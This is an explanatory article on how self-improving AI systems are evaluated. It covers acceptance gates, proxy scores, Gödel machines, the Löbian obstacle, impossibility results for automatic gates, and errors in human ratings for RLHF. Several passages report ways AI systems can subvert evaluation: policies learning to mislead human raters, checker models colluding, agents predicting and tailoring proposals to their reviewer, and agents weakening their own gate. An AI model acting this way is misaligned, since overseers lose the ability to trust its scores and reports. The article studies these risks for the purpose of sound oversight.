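# Checking AI self-improvement with human feedback and self-evaluation

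## What a self-improvement loop is and where human feedback enters it

Self-improvement means that an AI system helps make a better version of itself or its output. It can rewrite the instructions it works from, generate training data for its next version, or do some of the research that leads to a new model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, states that "better" means better according to some evaluator. Without an evaluator, a system can change itself, but nobody can tell whether it has improved.

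The idea of a self-improvement loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument assumes that someone or something can recognise the better design, which is a strong assumption once the designs exceed the understanding of the people judging them.

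AI researchers now use AI in their own work, and they disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using tools. Both groups need a way to tell whether a given change helped.

### Once round the loop

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write programs and run them, and that keeps working until the job is finished. Suppose one works from a page of instructions that it is allowed to edit. Its owners have 100 programming tasks, each with tests that the finished code must pass. With its current instructions, the agent solves 52 of the tasks.

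The agent looks through its failures and proposes adding a line to the page that says to run the existing tests before changing anything. The new version solves 57 of the 100 tasks, up from 52, so the new page replaces the old one. Next the agent proposes a line about writing shorter programs. The score drops to 55, so the owners' script discards that line, and the following round starts from the version that scored 57. This cycle of proposing changes, scoring them, and accepting or rejecting them is a *self-improvement loop*.

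*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of systems of this kind, gives the accept-or-reject step as a formula, in which $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the agent after $t$ rounds and $\widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_{t+1}$ is the candidate to replace it:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate passes,} \\ \mathcal{A}_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule that decides whether a candidate passes is the *acceptance gate*. The same survey defines progress as a change that improves the agent's later work. Passing the gate is weak evidence of that, because a score near 50 out of 100 can easily move by five points through luck, and each round selects again for changes that happen to suit those 100 tasks.

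A self-improvement loop can be small. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes, a coding agent edits the program that trains a language model, runs the training for five minutes, and measures how well the resulting model predicts text held back from training. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and reverts it otherwise. It cannot edit the measurement, and a person writes and revises the file of instructions it starts with. As a larger example, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists a self-modifying coding agent whose score on 50 software-repair tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, at a cost of about $7,000 in model fees.

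### What the score stands for

The owners of the coding agent do not care about the 100 tasks. They want good work on next year's bugs in their own software. That is the *target*: the performance that matters, on the tasks and under the conditions that the system will really meet. Nobody can measure it in an afternoon, so the loop runs on a *proxy*, a measurable score used in its place. The *policy* is the model or program whose behaviour the loop is meant to improve, and a *verifier* is anything that scores or checks an output or a change. Here the verifier is a test suite. It could also be a person, a proof checker, another model or the agent itself. (Chen, Wang and Qu keep the word "verifier" for checkers that come with a guarantee and call the others judges. The wider use is common and more convenient.)

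A proxy can diverge from its target without the loop's own score showing it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies of self-improvement in full and point to two clear cases. In one, a model trained against itself, and its own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on hidden answers did not change. In the other, a robot's revised skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were for. A related problem is *over-optimisation*, in which a loop optimises a proxy so hard that the target stops rising, or falls, while the proxy keeps rising.

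The usual protection is an *external signal*, meaning evidence about quality that the system under improvement neither writes nor controls. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) requires that the signal come from outside the model's internal representations, follow from what the model actually does, and be hard for the model to manipulate. The 100 tests qualify as long as the agent cannot access the files that contain them, but tests the agent wrote for itself do not. Dodgson and colleagues also rule out using a second model to check the first, because such pairs tend to slide into tacit cooperation. Human ratings do well on the first two requirements but less well on the third, since a model can learn to please its raters. A signal can also meet all three requirements and have little to do with the target. For example, Dodgson and colleagues tie their own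 system's survival to the storage space it holds, which is hard to fake but is not what most people want from an AI system.

### Where people come in

Even a loop that runs unattended contains human judgement, because somebody chose the 100 tasks and wrote the tests before it started. Loops differ in how much human judgement enters after that. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a human as *in* the loop when a person reviews every change, as when an engineer reads each new line of the agent's instructions before it takes effect. A human *on* the loop lets an automatic signal do the scoring, then audits the outcomes and decides what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study human-on-the-loop systems.

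People can also supply the score itself, and the standard way to do this at scale is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Training then adjusts the policy so that its answers get high predicted scores. Good expected his machine to learn in a similar way, through positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor, much as a child does.

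RLHF uses a reward model because people are too slow to rate every answer. The model can score millions of answers that no rater saw, and each score is an estimate of what a rater would have picked. Human feedback therefore mostly enters early, and the reward model stands in for the raters inside the loop. It reproduces the raters' mistakes and adds its own, and it can become less reliable as the policy starts producing answers unlike any that the raters compared.

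### Four things that can change

The coding agent edits its own instructions, but a loop can also change other things. Chen, Wang and Qu list outputs, policy, scaffolding and the research process in their conclusion. Scaffolding, or the harness, is everything around a model that turns it into an agent: instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them. Weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training.

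| What changes | What this would be for the coding agent | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | It rereads its program and fixes a bug before handing it in | Until the task ends |
| The model's weights | It learns from a collection of its own successful attempts | Until someone retrains the model or restores an old copy |
| The surrounding code | It edits its instructions, tools or memory | Until the next edit |
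| The research process | It plans and runs the experiments behind the next model | Into later models |

Unlike a bad answer, which disappears with the task, a bad line in a shared store of instructions keeps doing harm and can spread to other agents. What an auditor has to inspect also depends on the kind of change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss an agent that has rewritten everything around the model.

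Changes to the surrounding code are easy to make, but agents don't reliably make good ones. Chen, Wang and Qu report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark of reusable written procedures for agents, human-written procedures raised the share of tasks solved by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by language models gave no measurable gain.

Work on the research process has gone further than that result might suggest. The same survey describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. It chose data, launched runs and decided what to keep, and it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while the outside score did not improve, and the system began to count a high internal score against a candidate. It could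 make this correction because it had an outside score for comparison and people had set both the objective and the range of options. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

A loop can also alter its own verifier. Chen, Wang and Qu put work on evaluators in its own category, with 318 papers, and their main distinction is whether the evaluator stays fixed. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while *open-ended recursive self-improvement* also changes the criteria, which leaves nothing fixed to measure against. If the coding agent could rewrite the 100 tests, a jump from 57 to 80 might mean a better agent or easier tests. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026),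 a proposal for self-improving robots, therefore has a separate evaluator, which the system cannot alter, judge any change to the verifier.

### Why chess is easy to score and most work is not

A game with fixed rules gives a self-improvement loop a nearly ideal way to score results. The rules determine who won, a few lines of code can apply them, and they stay the same however strong the players become. Even when a chess program plays far better than the people who built it, they can still tell whether it won.

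Even so, the win shows only who won. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap from its memory, and that this would be "a hollow victory" for anyone who wanted to learn about intelligence. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, so that memorised openings would not help. In present-day terms, he distrusted winning as a proxy for intelligence and wanted to test the machine on positions it had not prepared for.

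Most work has no such rules. The effect of a piece of legal advice may show only years later, competent reviewers may disagree about it today, and a fluent mistake can read like good advice. Research plans are no easier to judge. Chen, Wang and Qu cite SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals with soundness scores from human reviewers, on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic. They add that judging a proposed direction is still a checking problem. But a verifier that takes the question as given cannot help anyone notice that the question is no longer worth asking.

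Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available verifiers by reliability. Formal checkers, such as programs that confirm each step of a mathematical proof, are the most reliable, and a sound one never passes a false proof. Execution comes second, which means running the code, the tests or the benchmark. It gives solid but incomplete evidence, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The checks can also be faulty. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiers automatically, reports flaws in benchmark checkers even after expensive expert review. Learned judges come third, including reward models and language models that grade answers. Their judgments are limited by their competence, and a policy can learn to exploit them. The model's own opinion, measured by its confidence or the agreement among its several attempts, is the least reliable. The less reliable verifiers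 cover more tasks. For example, a model can give an opinion on an essay, which a proof checker can't evaluate.

RLHF therefore sits fairly low in this order, among the learned judges, and for much everyday work nothing higher is available.

The survey's main observation is that self-improvement has succeeded most where the verifier ranks highest. It describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. That caution is justified, because the papers were sorted largely by keyword rules on titles and abstracts, with one person making corrections. The survey also suggests that researchers crowd into code and mathematics because results there are easy to check, so part of the pattern may reflect where researchers have put their effort. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares 22 domains and makes a stronger claim: self-improvement is possible only in domains where results can be checked, and capability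 determines only whether it is worthwhile there. It proposes this as a law that later results could refute.

At least one experiment, also in the survey, directly tests the bottom of the order. The Mirror Loop study had models from three providers criticise and revise their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round increased it again. The measure is awkward, though, because it records how much an answer changes, and a correct answer should stop changing.

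### The two questions

The first question is whether a loop that starts from human-supervised feedback can keep improving beyond what its supervisors can judge. In chess it can, because the rules determine who wins. With RLHF it is much less clear. If raters cannot tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, their choices contain little information about the difference, and the policy may become more convincing without becoming more correct. The reward model may also learn something more general than the raters' individual choices. To test this, an experimenter needs a better way to judge the results than the supervisors have, such as answers the supervisors don't know.

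The second question is how much the system's own judgment should count when someone decides which changes to keep. *Self-evaluation* is the system's judgment of its outputs or of a change to itself. It can be wrong and still useful. Suppose the coding agent claims to have solved 70 tasks when the tests show 52, and after a change it claims 75 when the tests show 57. It overestimates by 18 both times, so it is still right that the change helped. Now suppose another change raises the claim to 80 but lowers the real figure to 50. The gate accepts this change because it sees only that the claimed score rose, which can happen when the agent improves or when it overestimates more. A loop that selects changes by self-evaluation will accumulate both real improvements and changes that only inflate the agent's claims.

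Only an outside check can tell them apart, and published work often lacks one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. They found that 60% report results on tasks that were not used to choose the changes, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the outcomes.

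## What can be proved about a change before it is made

The strictest acceptance gate would allow a change only with a mathematical proof that the change helps. No change could pass because of a lucky score, and the gate would need no raters once it was running, because a short program can check a finished proof. But nobody knows how to write such proofs for most useful changes to a coding agent, and logic sets further limits that no amount of computing power can remove.

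### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the classic design of this kind. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The designer begins with a *utility function*, a formula for what counts as success. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

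$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state, including its program, and $Env$ is the state of its environment. The reward at time $\tau$ is $r(\tau)$, the present is $t$, and the machine's lifetime ends at $T$. The operator $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might respond. The formula already accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because that time leaves less for earning reward.

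The axioms describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, which events bring rewards or penalties, what the designer knows about the environment, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. They also describe the machine's starting program. A program can contain a description of itself because it can contain instructions for printing its own text.

Two parts of the program then run side by side. One is an ordinary problem-solver, which may start out quite poor. The other is the *proof searcher*, which tries out short programs that write proofs, and pairs each proof with a candidate rewrite. It looks for a theorem of one particular form:

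$$u(\text{switch to the new code at } t_1) > u(\text{keep the present code at } t_1)$$

When it finds one, the machine checks that $t_1$ has not passed and then hands control to the new code. It has no other way to start a rewrite.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the present code. Keeping it means continuing the search, so this value includes every better rewrite that the search might still find. A proof of the theorem therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for something better, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The utility of the new code likewise includes the effects of any later rewrites it makes to itself. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

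Some changes are easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is an edit that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The edit takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime, so the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of switching or of not switching. The coding agent's proposal to run the existing tests before changing anything is harder to prove useful. A proof would need axioms about next year's bugs and about how a language model responds to an extra line of instructions, and nobody has such axioms. If the owners wrote down false ones, the machine could prove that a change was useful when it wasn't.

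Even where a proof exists, the search for it can take too long. Schmidhuber's searcher works in phases and gives each proof-writing program $w$ a share of the time equal to its starting probability $P(w)$. If $w$ needs $f$ steps to write the proof, the whole search takes roughly $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber describes this as optimal in order of complexity, because the factor $1/P(w)$ stays the same as problems get harder, but that factor can still be enormous. With ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes on the order of $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but it must first use the slow searcher to prove that the speed-up is worthwhile.

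Engineers adopt unproved changes every day because the tests went well, and many of those changes work. Schmidhuber is therefore too quick to set aside the problem of improvements that nobody can prove useful, on the grounds that people cannot do much about them either. His design does let observations enter a proof, so a good test result could serve as a premise. But the axioms would then have to specify how well test results predict later success, which is the original problem.

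### Why a system cannot vouch for its successor's proofs

Another difficulty arises when the change is a whole new agent that will make its own decisions by proof. An agent cannot list everything that a smarter successor will do, so it has to approve the successor's way of deciding. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report by Fallenstein and Soares, examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Good's argument assumes that somebody can recognise the better design, and the report addresses the formal side of that assumption.

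The natural plan is for an AI and its successor to follow the same rule: act only when a fixed set of axioms proves that the action is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called agents that approve successors much like themselves *tiling* agents, because the pattern repeats. According to the announcement of their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the most straightforward way to formalize this runs into a difficulty of the kind Gödel found. They named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

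Löb's theorem concerns any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the system can prove the sentence "if this system proves statement X, then X is true". Then the system can already prove X. In symbols, with $\Box X$ for "the system $T$ proves $X$":

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box X \rightarrow X, \text{ then } T \vdash X$$

A reliable system can prove the sentence "if this system proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that it can prove anyway. If it proved that sentence for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising, because one would expect a reliable system to be able to prove the sentence for every X.

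Here is how the theorem blocks the plan.

1. The first agent must prove that whatever its successor does will be safe.
2. It can prove that the successor acts only when the shared axioms prove the action safe.
3. To finish the argument, it needs the step from "the axioms prove this action safe" to "this action is safe".
4. It doesn't know which actions the successor will choose, so it needs that step for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, the axioms would then prove that every possible action is safe, including actions that they also prove dangerous.

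Consistent axioms cannot supply the third step in every case. The agent could still check each of the successor's actions individually, but then it gains little from having a smarter successor.

One workaround is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. If the parent's axioms include the assumption that the child's axioms prove only true things, the parent can approve the child. But each successor must then have weaker axioms than its parent, until the axioms are too weak to approve another successor. A cruder option is to require no proof for successors that use exactly the same proof rule as the parent. The agents can then never improve their own logic, which may be among the things most worth improving.

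Parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed levels of strength with a variable, so that parent and child can run the same code. A comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* lists the technique's limitations. The basic version has to break safety into separate claims about individual moments. A proposed extension allows chains of successors of any finite length but not an infinite chain, and some goals remain hard to express.

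Infinite chains of agents have another problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each agent proves that its successor will make sure this happens, so it leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. A commenter on *Tiling Agents*, an Alignment Forum post, makes the general point that proving an action achieves a goal does not always mean the goal will be achieved.

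Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) establishes a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Giving up certainty looks more promising. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch initial tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. However, small risks then add up. If each handover had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a chain of 100 handovers would be 63%.

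These limits on proof don't directly stop coding agents, which don't approve changes by proving theorems, but they do affect how much a system's own verdict is worth. A formal system of this kind can prove its own reliability only if it is inconsistent. Such a proof would be a reason to stop using the system, because an inconsistent system can prove anything.

### No automatic gate gets every change right

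The Gödel machine rejects every change that it cannot prove useful. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no computer program, whatever method it uses, can accept every change that helps and reject every change that doesn't. Such a gate would be both *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a change that fails to improve the agent, and *complete*, meaning that it never rejects one that improves the agent.

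Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1; otherwise it scores 0. Let $p$ be the current program, which prints 0 and so scores 0. Suppose that somebody offers a gate $V$ that always returns an answer and is always right. An opponent can then write a candidate $q$ that works as follows:

1. On the input 0, $q$ runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$ itself. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
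2. If the gate's answer is "accept", $q$ prints 0.
3. If the gate's answer is "reject", $q$ prints 1.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

A gate can be trivially sound by rejecting every change, or trivially complete by accepting every change. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, is sound if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements.

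They acknowledge that this part of their result is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can decide about other programs. The more novel part concerns searching, which is an easier task. A searcher only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. It also fails, because the generator can offer one candidate that prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher does not, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current program.

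Real gates may use randomness, hidden code or memory, but the theorem still applies to them. If a randomized gate was wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could work through all the random outcomes and take the majority verdict, which would give the gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and an agent that sees enough acceptances and rejections can learn to predict the gate. If the gate has a memory, the candidate that defeats it changes over time, but there is always one.

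The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because the proof covers only fully automatic procedures. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. The reason is modest, since a theorem that does not cover people provides no evidence that they judge changes well.

### What returns when the limits are explicit

Guarantees become possible again once the owners limit the number of steps for running each candidate, the number of proposals, and the time for generating each proposal. The score now depends on whether a program prints 1 within the step limit. The gate runs every candidate up to that limit and returns the first one that beats the current program. Measured by this score, the gate accepts only improvements and always finds one if the proposals include one. The self-referential trick fails because $q$ has to run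 the gate inside itself, which takes more steps than the limit allows, so $q$ scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the limited score, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the agent solves fewer tasks. For example, an agent might solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for any to count under the time limit. Each update might then make one solution fast enough to count but lose another altogether.

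| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update meets the gate's criterion, so the gate accepts it, but the agent ends up solving half as many tasks. No candidate here refers to the gate or tries to exploit it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend running such tests routinely. It is not yet known how fast the gate's scores and the longer tests' scores can diverge when an agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

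The impossibility theorem has limited implications for ordinary systems. It guarantees that at least one candidate defeats any given automatic gate, but not that a real agent will propose such a candidate often. It still allows self-improvement, as well as useful gates for restricted kinds of change. The coding agent from earlier already works under such restrictions, with 100 tasks and a time limit on each, so its gate can determine exactly which version passes more tests in a given run. The theorem doesn't address the more serious doubt, which is whether results on those tests predict how well the agent will handle next year's bugs. The closest everyday counterpart to what the theorem describes is an agent that has learned to predict its reviewer and tailors its proposals to the prediction. Whether a given agent does this would have to be tested by experiment.

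### When a learner outgrows its data

Most AI systems learn from examples, so another useful guarantee would be that, with enough examples, the learner will do nearly as well as the best predictor available to it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine when a learner that modifies itself keeps this guarantee.

The setting is the theory of *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner picks a predictor from some family. The family is learnable if, for any error margin and confidence level, some fixed number of examples is enough to meet both, however the data are distributed. That number depends on the family's capacity, usually measured by its *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern.

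A self-modifying learner can also change the family of predictors it chooses from. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the set of all predictors the learner could reach through changes its own rule would approve. They prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because even if each version contains only one predictor, and so has a VC dimension of zero, the set of predictors the learner can reach by moving between versions can have an infinite VC dimension.

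Their example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. The learner may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its score. Suppose it has 20 data points, and the labels for these and all future points come from coin flips. Any predictor will be wrong about half the time on new points. Yet the learner's score steadily improves, because a polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign up to $d$ times, so a higher degree allows a closer fit. The simplest polynomial typically makes about eight mistakes on the 20 points. By degree 19 the learner can fit all 20 labels, but its error on new points is still 50%.

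A learner that counts only its fit to the data would stop growing once it had no mistakes left to remove. Wang and colleagues get unlimited growth by assuming that the learner also earns a bonus for capacity itself, an assumption most real systems would not meet. The harm in the 20-point example comes well before that.

New features, extra layers or a memory for retrieved examples can enlarge the family of predictors, while a different training algorithm usually searches the same family in a new order. The coding agent has similar options for enlarging its family of programs, such as adding a store of code templates or a separate planning step. Each addition may seem justified by the visible tests, but together they may allow more possible programs than 100 tasks are enough to distinguish.

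Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The first is a cap on capacity, chosen to suit the amount of data. The second is a clear gain on validation data, meaning examples kept out of training:

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error rate on the validation data, $\varepsilon_V$ is how far that rate might be from the true one, and $\tau$ is the smallest real gain worth accepting. Suppose $\varepsilon_V$ is 3 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1. The measured error must then fall by at least 7 points, so that a real gain of at least 1 point remains even if the old version looks 3 points worse than it is and the new one 3 points better. If the starting error is 30% and the best predictor under the cap has an error of 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 changes, because each must lower the true error by at least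 1 point. The coding agent's gain of five tasks in 100 would not pass. More validation data would allow a lower threshold, but halving $\varepsilon_V$ takes about four times as many examples.

These guarantees hold only if the owners choose the capped family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. They can then use the same data to judge many changes. If they adjust the cap or the margin after seeing results, they need fresh data or a method designed for reusing the old data. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate, because an agent that benefits from changing itself will tend to favour a weaker one. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

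The theory assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, but agents in use rarely meet this condition. Its guarantee must also hold for every possible kind of data, which is a very demanding standard. Large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds predict, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that large models fail. There is also no practical way to measure the capacity of everything a coding agent might turn itself into. For now, the result is more useful as a warning about agents that expand their own options based on a fixed set of tests than as a rule to apply in practice.

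### Fixing the score, the tasks and the budget first

Moser and colleagues' limited search and Wang and colleagues' two conditions both depend on choices that people make before the first proposal arrives. The coding agent's owners can make the same choices without proving anything. They write down the score, such as the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass. They specify the distribution of tasks, for example a random draw from last year's bug reports for their own software, including the slow and tedious ones. They also set the evaluation budget, such as ten minutes per task and no more than 20 proposals, with an occasional rerun at an hour per task to catch solutions that the shorter limit would miss.

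Extending the time limit from ten minutes to thirty partway through the loop can mislead in the same way as easier tests, because it can raise the score of an agent that has not changed. The owners may have good reasons to revise their terms, since the software and its bugs will change. If they do, they should test both the old and new versions of the agent under the new terms and start a fresh record. Statistical tests can then be used in place of proof, with a stated risk of error, as long as the evidence doesn't come from the agent alone.

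## Collecting human ratings and knowing their errors

A test suite can show whether the coding agent's bug fix works, but not whether its explanation of the fix is clear or its advice sensible. The usual outside evidence on those questions is human opinion. Its advantage is that the agent doesn't write it, but people make mistakes too, and some of those mistakes remain no matter how many raters there are.

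### Four ways to ask

| Method | What the rater does | What it measures | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two answers | Relative preference | Quick, but two bad answers still produce a winner |
| Rating scale | Gives one answer a score, such as 0 to 100 | Strength of approval | Quick, but people use the numbers differently |
| Thumbs up or down | Clicks a button after making a real request | A user's satisfaction at that moment | Almost free, but leaves out everyone who doesn't click |
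| Expert review | Checks the answer at length, using specialist knowledge | Correctness, or fit with a written standard | Slow and expensive |

Pairwise comparison is the standard method for RLHF. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects comparisons from unpaid visitors, who type a request, read answers from two models and choose the better one. They are often untrained and may spend only a minute on a choice.

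Careful verdicts cost much more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, and paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A verdict on a program took up to ten minutes and earned $1 to $9, depending on whether it was right and how confident the rater was. At those rates, 10,000 verdicts on programs would take up to about 1,700 hours and $90,000. The raters were college students, and senior engineers would charge more.

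### How often raters agree

*TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers. Two raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If every pair has one better answer, and each rater picks it with probability $p$ independently of the others, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 80% then implies that each rater is right about 89% of the time.

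That calculation depends on the raters making mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, they can agree often and still be wrong. Language models used as raters in the same test agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they were accurate or that similar training had given them similar preferences.

Wen and colleagues' programming raters shared some mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.) If the raters had made independent mistakes, their correlation with each other would have been about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. They probably shared mistakes because they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so many of them would accept a program that handled simple cases but failed on difficult ones. Passing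 the two easiest official tests predicted a program's verdicts better than correctness did.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of human ratings for cases where one person had scored the same item, or two very similar items, twice. In PRISM, 20% of 683 such pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were, and 17% of the paired scores for reworded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another wording.

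The ratings of the greeting and the reactor request probably went wrong for different reasons. Hardly anyone has a real opinion about the quality of a routine greeting, so a rater who must give a number gives an arbitrary one. The reactor request deserves a firm opinion, but the rater seems to have reacted to its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on many earlier survey studies, which found that people readily answer questions on which they have no settled view. They argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers.

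Raters sometimes disagree without making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes some disagreement to ambiguous questions and differing values, and notes that majority voting can leave some social groups under-represented. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so they can disagree even if each rates consistently. More ratings would only average two different qualities, so the owners need to ask a clearer question.

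### What more raters can fix

*Random error* varies from one rating to the next, as when a tired rater misreads an answer. *Systematic error* pushes ratings in the same direction. Suppose each score is the true value plus a shared bias $b$ and some independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical error of the average of $n$ scores, as a root mean square, is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

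With a bias of 5 points and noise of 20 points, the typical error is 20.6 points for one rater, 7.8 for 11 raters and 5.4 for 101. Adding more raters never brings the error below 5 points.

Taking a vote can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the agent gives two explanations of a bug, one confident and wrong, the other hesitant and right, and each rater independently prefers the wrong one with probability 0.6. For an odd number of raters $n$, the chance that the majority prefers the wrong explanation is

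$$P(\text{wrong majority}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

The table compares this with raters who are equally noisy but lean towards the right answer.

| Number of raters | Chance of a wrong majority if 60% prefer the wrong answer | Chance of a wrong majority if 60% prefer the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 101 raters, the owners would get nearly the same verdict each time they repeated the exercise, but they could not tell from the votes alone which column applied to them.

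A rater's preference for confident answers is easy to miss because confident answers are often right. If the more confident answer is right in 80 of 100 pairs, a rater who always picks it scores 80% without checking anything. But a policy trained on those choices will learn to sound confident everywhere, so confidence will no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

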